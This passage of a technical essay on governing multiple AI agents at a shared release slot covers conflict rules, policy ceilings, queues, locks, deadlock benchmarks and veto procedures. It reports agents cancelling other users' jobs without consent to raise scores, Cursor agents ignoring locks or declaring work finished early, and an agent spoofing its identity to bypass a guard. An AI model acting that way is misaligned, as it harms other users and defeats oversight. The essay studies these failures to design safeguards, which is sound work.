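The maxims can disagree about the same pair of rules. Suppose management writes in January that R may release fixes for live faults during a freeze, and in April that no agent may release during a freeze. R may release if the January rule prevails because it is more specific, but not if the April rule prevails because it is later. The first maxim does not help, because both rules come from management. A further legal maxim, that a later general law does not repeal an earlier special one, favours R. But that would be the wrong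 answer if management wrote the April rule because one of R's weekend fixes had gone badly. The dates and wording do not show why management wrote it, so the April rule should state whether it ends R's exception.

A fixed way of combining the maxims can also fail to produce any answer. Suppose management has written four rules:

| Month | Rule |
|---|---|
| January | R may release fixes for live faults during a freeze |
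| February | No agent may release to the login service |
| March | Agents may release changes that have passed the tests |
| April | No agent may release during a freeze |

During a freeze, R asks to release a tested fix for a live fault in the login service, and all four rules match. The company compares each permission with each prohibition. It prefers the more specific rule where one rule's cases all fall within the other's, and the later rule where they do not. The results are:

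- January beats April, because it is more specific.
- April beats March, because it is later.
- March beats February, because it is later.
- February beats January, because it is later.

Every rule loses to another, so the maxims give no decision. This circle arises because specificity can compare only some pairs of rules. Ordering rules by their author's rank and then by date puts them all in a single list, so no circle can form provided that no two rules tie, although the result may still be one that nobody wanted. People who rank pairs of rules by hand, as in AgenticRei, can create the same kind of circle by accident, so the software should check for circles before it accepts a new ranking.

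### Narrow a rule so that the conflict disappears

Another option is to change the rules so that they no longer overlap. Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2009), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, write each norm as a permission, prohibition or obligation on an action, with constraints on details such as size or place. Two norms conflict if they can apply to the same agent and action and some values satisfy both sets of constraints. Their method then curtails one of the norms by narrowing it to exclude those values.

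Let x be the number of lines that a release changes. Suppose R may release during a freeze if x ≤ 200, but nobody may release during a freeze if x > 50. The rules conflict when 50 < x ≤ 200. The company can remove the conflict by curtailing either rule. If it curtails the permission, R may release during a freeze only when x ≤ 50. If it curtails the prohibition as it applies to R, the prohibition binds R only when x > 200.

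Curtailment can split one norm into several. Let y be the number of files changed, and suppose the prohibition covers only releases with x > 50 and y > 3. R's permission still applies within its original scope when x ≤ 50 or y ≤ 3, so the drafter needs two permissions, one for releases with x ≤ 50 and another for those with both x ≤ 200 and y ≤ 3. Several such conflicts can produce a long list of these smaller norms.

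The method still requires deciding which norm to narrow, and Vasconcelos and colleagues show how the maxims about higher and later rules can settle this. Unlike a conflict rule applied at run time, the method lets R's team read in advance exactly where R's permission ends. The "unless" clause in the Cedar example is a curtailment written by hand. The company should also keep the original text of each norm, because R's permission should regain its full scope if the company later repeals the prohibition.

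### Set a ceiling that an agent's policy can only lower

Sometimes one of the two authorities clearly ranks above the other, as when a company owns a system and a team configures an agent to use it. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) handles this case with two tiers of policy. The owner of a data source writes a policy that sets the most any agent may do. A second policy, written for a particular agent, can only narrow those permissions, just as each hop in a chain of delegation can only narrow the permissions it receives.

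Each call is denied by default, and only the owner's policy can make it eligible to proceed. The results, from most to least restrictive, are deny, defer and permit, where "defer" holds the call for a decision outside the agent. Once the owner's policy has made a call eligible, the more restrictive of the two tiers' results applies.

Suppose the company lets R release to the login and payment services and change up to 50 files at a time. The repair team's policy for R covers only the login service but sets a limit of 80 files. R may then release only to the login service and change up to 50 files at a time. The team's higher limit has no effect, and nobody has to decide which policy is more specific or more recent.

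Millstone and colleagues prove that the order of the rules makes no difference and that the agent's policy cannot raise the owner's limit. Both results require that every call pass through the guard and that the platform supply the agent's identity separately from the call. If the identity came from the call itself, R could pose as an agent with no policy of its own and gain every permission up to the owner's limit. Neither result protects against a mistake in the owner's tier, where one added permission can raise the limit for every agent.

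They tested a system built on this design in 3,621 trials with four models and simulated versions of two business applications. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer or a forbidden action took effect. In the main comparison, 57.6% of trials failed when agents had only written instructions, and 0.2% failed when they also had the guard. The guard also stopped some useful work, and the share of tasks completed fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. After weighting for groups of similar tasks, the share completed both usefully and safely still rose by about 22 percentage points. The guard filtered and masked data as well as applying the two tiers, so the trials do not show how much of the improvement came from the ceiling.

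Two tiers do not settle a dispute between equals such as the repair and security teams, because neither team owns the other's rules and so neither can set the other's ceiling. Management can set one for both. It could put the freeze and its exception for live faults into the owner's policy, and let the repair team restrict R further, for example to fixes that have passed the tests.

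## Choose which eligible agent goes first

Several agents can still be free to use the slot after the conflict rule settles what each may do. Suppose no freeze applies, R has a fix ready, F has a new function ready, and S raises no block. Then E \ B = {R, F}, and the company needs a selection rule that picks exactly one of them.

The guard should remove blocked agents before it applies this rule. If it picked R and then checked for blocks, S's block on R would leave the slot empty even though F could have used it.

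An agent starves if it keeps asking for the slot but never gets it. The table compares six common selection rules.

| Rule | Information it needs | How an agent can manipulate it | Can an agent starve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | A ranking of agents or kinds of work | Label a new function as a fix | Yes, if higher-ranked requests keep coming |
| Queue | The order in which requests arrived | Reserve a place before the work is ready | No, if every turn ends |
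| Rotation | An up-to-date list of agents | Register under several names to get more turns | No, if every turn ends |
| Lock with an expiry time | Who holds the lock and when it expires | Keep renewing the lock, or send requests faster than anyone else | Yes, unless waiting agents form a queue |
| Auction | A bid from each agent and a budget to pay it from | Agree with other bidders to bid low | Yes, if others keep outbidding it |
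| Lead agent | What each agent needs and what its work is worth | Exaggerate in messages to the lead | Yes, unless the lead has to follow a rule that prevents it |

Fixed priority suits the slot if some work is plainly more urgent, such as repairing a broken service. F can then wait indefinitely during a long run of faults. That may be acceptable, but the company should alert a person once F has waited for, say, a day, because a wait that long means either that the service is in serious trouble or that somebody is mislabelling ordinary changes as repairs.

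A queue treats R and F alike. The deployment software should record when each request arrives, since an agent could backdate its own timestamp. The software also needs a rule for ties, and it must skip a blocked agent at the head of the queue, or S's block on R would hold up F as well. R can keep its place until the block ends. To combine the two rules, the company can keep one queue for repairs and another for everything else, and serve the repair queue first.

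### Social laws

Robots that share a floor need a selection rule wherever their paths cross. Shoham and Tennenholtz formally define a social law as a set of pairs (a, φ), where φ describes the states in which the law forbids action a. For a junction, a could be "enter the junction" and φ could be "another robot reached it first".

The designer also lists focal states, the states agents may want to move between. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent has a legal plan for getting from the first to the second whatever the other law-abiding agents do. A law against all movement prevents collisions, but it isn't useful because no robot can reach its destination. R can't have this guarantee at the release slot, because S may legally block every release. The company can promise only that R will get a turn if R stays unblocked.

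Shoham and Tennenholtz compared several laws for m robots on a square grid of n rows and n columns. One law makes every robot follow the same winding loop through the whole grid. No robots collide, but a robot may have to travel around the entire grid to reach an adjacent square. Another gives each robot its own time slices, a form of rotation. A journey can then take about m times as long as on an empty grid, and the designer has to reprogram the robots whenever one joins or leaves.

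Their preferred law lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the first and uses a queue at each junction. If two robots arrive together, the one travelling along a column goes first. On a large grid with relatively few robots, a journey that would take t steps on an empty grid takes at most about t + 2n steps, so a journey of n steps takes at most about three times as long. The robots can still plan their own routes.

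Finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. A problem can have several useful laws. *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) proposes choosing one that constrains the agents as little as possible, so that they can adapt when their abilities or goals change. By that standard, a queue is better than fixed time slices for the release slot, because R waits only if another agent is ahead of it. With time slices, R may have to wait even when the release slot is empty.

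### Why a queue needs memory

Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, show that some goals are out of reach for any rule that depends only on the current state. They call such rules static. In their example, a producer makes one unit of a good at a time. Two consumers, c₁ and c₂, each need one unit, and each starts a new job as soon as it finishes the last, so both soon want the good again. Whenever both ask, a static rule has to give the same answer as last time. It has three options:

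- forbid the producer to serve c₁, so c₁ starves
- forbid the producer to serve c₂, so c₂ starves
- forbid neither, so the producer may serve c₁ every time

In the temporal logic that Huang and colleagues use, the third option satisfies AG(request → EF served), which means that after any request the consumer can eventually get the good. It fails the stronger condition AG(request → AF served), which would guarantee that the consumer eventually gets it.

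A dynamic normative system adds a normative state, q, which records the information about the past that the rule depends on. One function, δₙ(s, q), lists the actions forbidden when the world is in state s and the normative state is q. Another, δᵤ(q, s), updates q. Under rotation, q is the number of the consumer whose turn it is. When q = 1, the producer has to serve c₁. Then q becomes 2, and the producer has to serve c₂. Under a queue, q is the list of waiting consumers in order of arrival. Rotation and the queue both satisfy both conditions.

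If R and F each always have another change ready, they are in the same position as the consumers. Fixed priority is a static rule, so the lower-ranked agent never gets a turn. A lottery also needs no memory, but Huang and colleagues' model doesn't cover it because the model has no probabilities. With fair draws between two agents, the chance that F loses ten draws in a row is about one in a thousand. That may be good enough for routine releases, but it doesn't guarantee F a turn.

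Rules that use memory are harder to find automatically. Deciding whether a suitable dynamic system exists is EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and the system may need exponentially many normative states. This hardly matters for one release slot, because an engineer can write a queue by hand. The engineer does have to store the queue where a restart won't erase it, because F loses its guarantee without a record of how long it has waited.

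A new agent may also need to know which rule is in force. Huang and colleagues show that if every consumer is always requesting the same good, a newcomer that sees only who else wants it cannot tell rotation from a queue. If the newcomer can cancel its request and ask again, it can work out the rule from how the order of service changes. The company can make these experiments unnecessary by telling each agent the rule when it joins.

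### Locks that expire

A queue prevents starvation only if every turn ends. If R crashes while holding the slot, F waits forever unless R's lock expires.

Expiry creates a different problem, because an agent may not notice that its lock has expired. Suppose R takes a ten-minute lock at noon and then stalls. The lock expires, and F takes a new one at 12:11. At 12:12 R resumes and sends its release. The deployment software can prevent two releases by numbering the locks. If R has lock 41 and F has lock 42, the software rejects any release with a number below 42. A release already in progress when its lock expires needs its own rule, such as an automatic extension until it finishes.

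Coding agents have had trouble with locks. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes an experiment at Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, in which agents of equal status claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. Some agents held the lock for too long or never released it, and others changed the file without taking it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Lin's follow-up post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, reports that more prompting did not help.

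An expiry time would deal with forgotten locks but not with agents that ignore the lock. To stop those agents, the deployment software has to reject any deployment by an agent that does not hold the lock. Cursor also tried letting agents work without locks and rejecting an edit if the file had changed since the agent read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks because no agent was responsible for the whole project.

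### Deadlock among dining philosophers

Locks can cause deadlock when an action needs two resources. Suppose a release needs both the slot and a test machine. If R takes the slot and waits for the machine while F takes the machine and waits for the slot, neither can proceed. Refusals can also cause deadlock, but this one results from the order in which the agents take the resources.

The standard illustration is a puzzle from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, every fork is taken and nobody can eat.

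Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had language models play the dining philosophers in *DPBench*. At each step an agent could grab its left fork, grab its right fork, release its forks or wait. An agent with both forks ate and then put them down. An episode lasted up to 30 steps and counted as a deadlock if every agent held exactly one fork, or if the steps ran out before the agents had eaten their target number of meals. In one mode the agents acted one after another and saw the results of earlier moves, and in the other they all acted at once.

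| Model | Deadlocks when agents act in turn | Deadlocks when agents act at once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 55% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 70% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 90% |
| Random moves | 0% | 13.3% |

When the agents acted at the same time, every model deadlocked more often than random moves did, although with 20 episodes GPT-5.2's result could be chance. Agents that reason alike tend to reach for the same side at the same moment, and random moves break that pattern. Acting in turn removed the problem for three of the five models. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed often because it waited too much, on about 36% of its moves in the deadlocked episodes. A selection rule cannot make an agent use its turn, which is another reason to set an expiry time.

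Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed only the rules and prompts around Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most deadlocks. The agents still acted at the same time.

| Change | Deadlocks | Meals per step, whole group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.146 |
| One round of messages before each action | 86.7% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.532 |
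| Advice to predict what neighbours will do | 5% | 0.585 |
| Advice to wait sometimes before grabbing | 0% | 0.275 |
| A rule for which fork to take first | 0% | 0.733 |

A single round of messages made no detectable difference. All the agents announce their plans at the same time, so an agent that finds a clash cannot know which agent will give way. With three rounds, they can revise their plans and see the revisions before acting, but this takes four to five times as many model calls. Letting the agents remember the previous three or five steps didn't measurably help.

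The best result came from adding a paragraph to the prompt that told even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered philosophers to take the left. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork first, and the one who misses it holds nothing, so the philosophers cannot all be holding one fork at the same time. For R and F, the equivalent rule is that every agent takes the test machine before the release slot.

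An agent can still starve even when deadlock is impossible. When two philosophers grabbed the same fork, the test software gave it to the one with the lower number. If that philosopher asks for the fork again right after each meal, a neighbour who must also pick up that fork first never eats. On a fairness scale where 1 means equal meals, the ordering rule scored 0.409, compared with 0.692 for three rounds of messages. A company that uses an ordering rule should therefore also keep a queue for each resource.

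Under identical rules, the deadlock rate ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the model, so Hasan and BusiReddyGari go too far when they conclude that the protocol determines the outcome, not the model's capability. They tested the prompt changes and the extra rounds of messages on only one model, with 20 episodes each, and no deadlocks in 20 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. Stronger models have appeared since. The effect of the ordering rule is still large, and the rule is very easy to try.

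### Auctions and lead agents

Unlike queues and ordering rules, an auction takes account of how much each release is worth, because agents bid credits to go first. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the slot is worth nine credits to R's team and six to F's, and both bid those amounts, R wins and pays six. F gains nothing by exaggerating, because outbidding R would mean paying nine credits for a slot worth six to its team.

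That argument holds for a single auction. If the teams bid every day from a limited budget, they have reason to save credits, and R might have none left when the service fails. R's bid may also be too low because customers bear much of the harm from an outage. An auction is probably better for routine work, such as spare computing time, than for urgent repairs.

A lead agent can weigh such considerations without a price, but it needs a narrow job. Cursor once made a single agent responsible for planning, assigning tasks, reviewing code and merging changes. Lin reports that the agent began to pause at random and declare the work finished too early. Cursor also tried a separate agent that had to approve every change, which became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers. At the release slot, the lead should choose the order and leave the checking to S.

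The specification should attach the lead's powers to a role instead of a named agent, so that another agent can take over if the lead fails. *Dynamic assignment of roles, rights and responsibilities in normative multi-agent systems* (Derakhshan, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2013) describes a way to assign and reassign rights and duties through roles while a system runs. The power to order releases would belong to whichever agent is lead, just as a club's duty to send out an agenda falls on whoever is secretary. The company still has to decide whose agent will be lead, because F's team may not trust a lead run by R's team.

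### One agent for everyone or one for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams without a lead, in which each user had a separate agent, with a single coordinator that received every user's request. The 77 scenarios covered a shared computing budget (25), a queue for merging code (3), a clinic's calendar (24) and group orders or bookings (25). The study used five models, though not all of them in every setting, and usually ran each scenario 20 times.

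In the computing scenarios, between four and sixteen researchers requested overnight jobs that together exceeded the budget. In one case, four researchers wanted a total of 288 million tokens from a budget of 100 million. One needed test results for an executive review on Monday, and another said that her work could wait until Friday. The agents had to infer priorities from such remarks. Each score is the value of the completed work as a share of the value of the best possible plan.

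| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, without messages | 7% | 2% |

Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. The share of agents that acted at least once fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. Larger teams also had different jobs and budgets, so size may not explain the whole drop. Scores tended to be lower when a smaller share of agents acted and when more tokens were used on jobs that never finished.

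Adding a lead raised the score at every team size. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, while in others it could only advise. Across all versions, the gain was between 13 and 57 percentage points of the best possible score. A lead told to rank jobs strictly by value even beat the coordinator in teams of four and eight. That comparison is not quite fair to the coordinator, because its instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone", while every lead was told to put the budget where it would do the most good.

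The merge queue is more like the release slot. Four users each wanted a change merged before a deadline, but the test machines could not process all four in time. Averaged over three scenarios, teams achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, compared with 92% and 93% for the coordinator. The queue was first come, first served, and teams merged the more valuable change first in only 19% to 49% of pairs. The table shows the hardest scenario, which had a single test machine.

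| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Team without a lead | 65% | 55% |
| Lead added, with no further guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Agents know the release manager's priority order | 97% | 67% |
| Agents know the order, and the last change drops out at once | 83% | 95% |
| Lead and agents know the order | 45% | 67% |
| Lead and agents know the order, and the lead drops the last change at once | 95% | 96% |
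| One coordinator | 79% | 79% |

Adding a lead without guidance made results worse. A stated priority order helped both models, and Sonnet 5 did much better when the lowest-ranked change also dropped out at the start. Testing a change that can't make the deadline takes machine time from the others. The rows with a priority order rest on only four or five episodes each, so small differences between them mean little. The results suggest that the company should write down the order and the cut-off first, and add a lead only if the agents still fail to follow them.

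The selection rule was not the main problem in the other two settings. Clinic agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar by moving routine appointments. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, separate agents did worse than the coordinator with every one of the five models. For 80% of the patients that the Opus 5 agents failed to book in time, at least one agent had all the facts. Clearer instructions, including a rule against offering urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, raised the success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both improved rates were higher than the coordinator's.

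With group orders, the first agent to check out decided the result for everyone. One user in each group made a particular request, and the coordinator met it about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that checked out had almost always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it checked out before the message reached its context. In reruns of failed episodes, letting only a lead check out did no better than a plain rerun. When checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% of the failed Opus 5 episodes succeeded, compared with 45.5% in a plain rerun. The guard at the release slot could also check that an agent has read its messages before clearing it.

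### When overstepping raises the score

In the computing scenarios, any agent could cancel any other user's job because the software did not check who owned it. Paliskara and colleagues counted it as a takeover when an agent cancelled another user's job or cut its workers to zero without the owner's agreement and without telling the owner. The GPT and Qwen models averaged 3.9 to 7.1 takeovers per episode, Sonnet 5 averaged 0.59, and Opus 5 had none. Another language model judged whether the owner had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.

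Episodes with takeovers usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without them. A likely reason is that cancelling a less important job leaves more of the budget for a valuable one, and the score counted only the value of finished work. A company that chose its model or selection rule by output alone could therefore reward agents for overriding other users. It should count takeovers separately when comparing options, and its software should refuse a cancellation unless the job's owner or an authorised lead has approved it.

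## Set how a block is raised, ended and overridden

A specification that entitles S to block a release also has to set the procedure for blocking. Suppose R has a fix ready and asks for the slot at 10:00. The specification has to determine whether R needs S's approval or may proceed unless S objects, what happens if S doesn't respond, and whether S has to give a reason. It also has to determine when a block ends, whether it can stop a release that has started, and who can overrule S.

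### Approval beforehand or a window for objections

Under an approval rule, R waits until S agrees. Under an objection rule, R announces the release and may go ahead at 10:30 unless S has blocked it by then. Approval gives better protection against a harmful release, but S has to answer every request. Mirsky and colleagues warn that repeated requests become a burden when the approver is a person, and that escalating a decision to someone without the context, time or expertise to judge it is ineffective.

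The window can also open after the act. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) gives a standard for agents with ambiguous instructions, such as a request to cancel a reservation when two might match. The agent may cancel if it has checked that only one matches or if the user has named the one to cancel. It may also cancel one and then report the second match, if the user can still undo the cancellation. At the release slot, a window after the act would suit a change that R can roll back in a minute, but not one that deletes customer records.

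The window should start when S receives the notice, because S can't object to a notice that is stuck in a failed message queue. The window should also last longer than most of S's checks. If S finishes 95% of its checks within 20 minutes, a 20-minute window cuts off one check in twenty, so S should be able to extend the window once by reporting that a check is still running.

### What silence means

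Let p be the probability that the release is harmful, H the harm it would do, and V the value of acting now instead of waiting. If the window closes and S has sent nothing, R should go ahead when:

pH < V

With H = 100 and V = 5, the break-even risk is 5%. At a 3% risk, the expected harm is 3, which is less than V, so R should treat silence as clearance to release. At a 6% risk, the expected harm is 6, so R should wait.

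The probability to use is the risk given that S is silent, which depends on whether S has looked. Suppose 6% of releases are harmful, and S's checks catch 60% of those but also wrongly block 5% of the good ones. If S checked and did not object, the risk is:

(0.06 × 0.4) / (0.06 × 0.4 + 0.94 × 0.95) ≈ 2.6%

R should then go ahead. If S had crashed, the risk would still be 6% and R should wait. S should therefore send a message when it finishes a check, even if it has no view on the release, so that the software can distinguish a completed check from a crash.

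Published designs differ on what happens when nobody decides in time. *Right to History* (2026) describes software that holds an agent's action until a person responds, and rejects the action if the request times out. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) proposes committees that could veto military uses of AI research. When a university receives a defence grant, its committee would have 30 days to decide, and no decision would mean permission. That default prevents a committee from stopping a project by never meeting, but anyone who can delay the committee past day 30 can defeat its veto.

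### Whether S has to give a reason

S can block faster if it doesn't have to give a reason, which matters if it notices something odd a minute before a release. But a reason gives R something to fix and lets a third party check whether S is right.

de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, compared rules for handling objections. Six language-model evaluators, with specialities such as proofs, simplicity and cost, judged six designs for a protocol that lets computers agree even if some of them misbehave. All six designs met the stated technical requirements.

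| Rule | Designs accepted |
|---|---|
| Any evaluator can veto | 0 of 6 |
| The average score must reach 0.6 | 6 of 6 |
| Only objections that name a checkable flaw count, with other filters | 2 of 6 |
| The same, after the evaluators adjusted its settings | 3 of 6 |

Under the first rule, evaluators focused on proofs rejected the efficient designs, and those focused on efficiency rejected the designs with clear proofs. Under the third, an evaluator that objected had to withdraw its objection or accept a rebuttal before the design could pass. That rule also removed designs that scored no better than a rival on any criterion and worse on at least one, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of requiring reasons. The experiment ran each rule only once. Accepting more designs is not always better, because averaging would let through a fatal flaw that only one evaluator had noticed.

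A reasonable compromise for the release slot is to let S block immediately without giving a reason, but to end the block after an hour unless S has reported a flaw that R can reproduce.

### How long a block lasts

A block that expires after a fixed time may end before the flaw is fixed. It is better to end the block when R meets a stated condition, such as passing the test that exposed the flaw, and to set a date by which S must renew it with current evidence. The block should cover the flaw and not just one version of the fix, or R could escape it by changing a code comment and resubmitting. Sahoo and colleagues propose reviewing every veto once a year, which may suit a research licence but is too slow for a release.

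When a block ends, the waiting release should pass the permission checks again before it goes out. *Right to History* describes a design that rechecks a held action after a person approves it, because the agent's permissions may have changed while the action waited. At the release slot, R's authority might have expired or a freeze might have begun during the wait.

*When AI Agents Commit* (2026) adds that a successful check must be protected from being invalidated until the action uses it. If the guard checks for blocks at 10:30 and the release starts at 10:31, the guard will miss a block that S sends in between. The deployment software can prevent this by checking for blocks and starting the release in one indivisible step. Any later block then applies to an action in progress.

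### Stopping an action that has begun

Whether a late block works depends on what the action has already done. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. The paper's software lets the bookings go through at once because it can cancel them later, perhaps for a fee. It holds the email until everything else has settled, because nobody can unsend an email. If the flight booking fails, the software cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

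They tested several methods on 500 messages that should never have gone out:

| Method | Invalid messages sent |
|---|---|
| Hold the message until the whole action settles | 0 |
| Send it and try to compensate afterwards | 400 |
| Hold messages, but with this one wrongly classified | 300 |
| No protection | 500 |

Two other methods that held the message back also sent none, and every method in the comparison delivered all 500 valid messages. A late block can therefore stop an irreversible effect that the software is still holding, but only if someone has classified the effect correctly.

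*Cordon* (2026) uses a similar rule. Its software holds an action's external effects until the action is valid under the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the policy in force. Once an effect has left the system, it can only be audited or compensated for. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that compensation is a separate operation, which needs its own permissions and can itself fail. For example, if S's block cancels R's deployment key halfway through a release, R can no longer roll the release back, so the specification should grant rollback permission separately. An error message also does not prove that a release had no effect, so the software should inspect the service before retrying.

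### Who hears an appeal

Neither S's team nor R's should hear an appeal against S's block, since both have a stake in the result. Sahoo and colleagues propose that a board independent of the original committee could reverse a veto for an error of procedure or fact. For releases, an on-call engineer from a third team could hear the appeal.

An appeal about a live fault needs a deadline, because an answer the next day amounts to a refusal. The specification should state whether the block stands during the appeal. The company can decide this by comparing pH with V again. An override should lift one named block and leave S able to block other releases. If the engineer overturns nine in ten of S's blocks, the company should probably change S's checks or narrow what S is entitled to block.

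### Two-phase commit: any party may refuse

Some releases need several agents to act together. Suppose a fix changes the service and its database, and either change alone would break the login page. R, S and a database agent must then all go ahead or all stop. Database engineers have an exact procedure for this, called two-phase commit, which Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, describe. A coordinator collects the participants' answers:

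1. Every participant starts in a working state, in which it may refuse at any time.
2. The first participant that is ready to go ahead enters a prepared state and notifies the coordinator.
3. The coordinator asks the others to prepare, and each one either does so or refuses.
4. If all the participants are prepared, the coordinator decides to commit and instructs everyone to go ahead.
5. Until it commits, the coordinator may cancel the whole action, for example because an answer is late.

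A single refusal cancels the release, no reason is needed, and silence also leads to cancellation. But a participant gives up its right to refuse once it becomes prepared, so S cannot agree to the release and then block it. A successful run with N participants takes 3N − 1 messages, or eight for these three agents.

The coordinator is the weak point. If it crashes after all three agents have reported that they are prepared, they cannot tell whether it decided to commit or to cancel. S could act on a cancelled release, or withdraw when the others may already have gone ahead. A timeout cannot help because either default could be wrong, so all three have to wait until someone repairs the coordinator.

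Three-phase commit adds a round in which the coordinator tells the participants that everyone has agreed, then waits for their acknowledgements before it commits. *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) presents this as a solution to the problem of a coordinator that fails. Gray and Lamport were more sceptical of protocols that appoint a replacement coordinator, because two processes might both claim the role and send orders to the participants. Their solution, Paxos Commit, uses 2F + 1 coordinators and can make progress while F + 1 of them work, so three coordinators can survive one failure. A company doesn't need to build this itself if it records the decision in a database that already uses this kind of method to replicate its data.

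Two-phase commit assumes that a faulty participant stops rather than misbehaves, so it doesn't protect against an agent that releases an action after a cancellation. Mohammadi and colleagues add that ordinary web services and email servers have no prepared state. If an action has two irreversible effects on such services, the first may go out before the second fails.

### How many blockers to have

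Suppose each of k independent blockers wrongly stops a good action 5% of the time and catches a harmful one 60% of the time. A good action gets through with probability 0.95<sup>k</sup>, and at least one blocker catches a harmful action with probability 1 − 0.4<sup>k</sup>. The last column of the table assumes that 3% of actions are harmful and assigns a loss of 100 to each harmful action that gets through and 5 to each good action stopped.

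| Blockers | Good actions that survive | Harmful actions caught | Cost per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 60% | 1,443 |
| 2 | 90% | 84% | 953 |
| 3 | 86% | 94% | 884 |
| 5 | 77% | 99% | 1,128 |
| 10 | 60% | Over 99.9% | 1,946 |

Three blockers are cheapest here. After that, the good actions lost cost more than the extra harm prevented.

Real blockers are rarely independent. If three of them run the same model with the same instructions, they may all miss the same flaw, and at worst they catch no more than one would. Blockers with conflicting standards can together reject far more than independent mistakes would explain. If the six evaluators in the experiment by de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz had each wrongly vetoed 5% of designs at random, the chance of rejecting all six designs would have been about one in 2,900. The company should give each blocker a different matter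 to check and let it block only on that matter.

### When R may buy out a block

In some cases R's team could pay to go ahead. The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguished three ways to protect an entitlement. Applied to S's block, they are:

| Protection | When R may go ahead over a block | Who sets the price |
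|---|---|---|
| Property rule | If S's team agrees to sell | S's team |
| Liability rule | If R's team pays damages | A third party, such as management |
| Inalienability | Never, even if S's team wants to sell | Nobody |

Suppose a release is worth 8 credits to R's team and would cost S's team 12. Under a property rule, S's team will not accept less than 12 and R's team will not pay more than 8, so the release does not happen. This is the right result because the release would harm S's team more than it would benefit R's.

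A liability rule gives the same result if management sets damages at 12. If management underestimates the harm and sets them at 5, R releases, and R's team gains 3 after paying. S's team loses 7 after receiving the damages, so the two teams together lose 4. Setting damages too high can prevent a worthwhile release. If the release were worth 15 and damages were 20, R would hold back, and the teams would miss a net gain of 3. A liability rule is still useful when there is no time to negotiate, or when S's team would hold out for most of the gain.

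A block that protects people outside the negotiation, such as customers whose data is at risk, should be inalienable, meaning that its holder cannot sell it. Suppose customers bear 10 of the 12 credits of harm and S's team bears only 2. If S's team could sell its consent, it might do so for 3 credits, leaving both teams better off and the customers 10 credits worse off.

### Bargaining between two parties

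The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that parties can often settle such conflicts by bargaining. According to the Coase theorem, as stated in *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021), if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties reach the same efficient outcome whoever holds the right. In the example with 8 and 12 credits, if R had the right to release, S's team would pay R's team between 8 and 12 credits to hold back. The release does not happen whichever team holds the right, so the right affects only who pays.

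The proof assumes that the parties are rational, know each other's gains and losses, and value a right equally whether or not they already hold it. It also assumes that payments do not change how much harm a party will accept, and that reaching a deal takes no money or effort. Software agents can exchange offers with little effort, but S's team has a reason to exaggerate its loss.

Deryugina and colleagues also report a proof that the theorem holds for more than two parties only if those on each side can coordinate. Most of the substantial environmental bargains they found involved more than two parties, but they could not tell whether those bargains reached the best outcome. Disputes over who held the right were a major reason parties went to court instead of bargaining. The company should therefore decide who holds the right to block before expecting the teams to trade it.

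*Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption of perfect knowledge. In its model, one firm's output harms a second firm downstream, and both have to learn which choices pay best. Without payments from the downstream firm, the upstream firm learns to choose what is best for itself. If that differs from what is best for the two together, their joint loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With payments, the average loss per round tends to zero. The downstream firm first searches for the lowest payment that gets the upstream firm to choose each output level, halving the range of possible payments at each step. It then learns which level is worth paying for.

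Scheid and colleagues ran their simulation for five million rounds, far more than the number of releases a company will ever make. Their method also relies on the upstream firm learning to take whichever option pays best in each round. An agent that held a block might instead refuse small payments to teach the other agent to offer more. Scheid and colleagues leave open the case of more than two agents.

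### Many owners of one block

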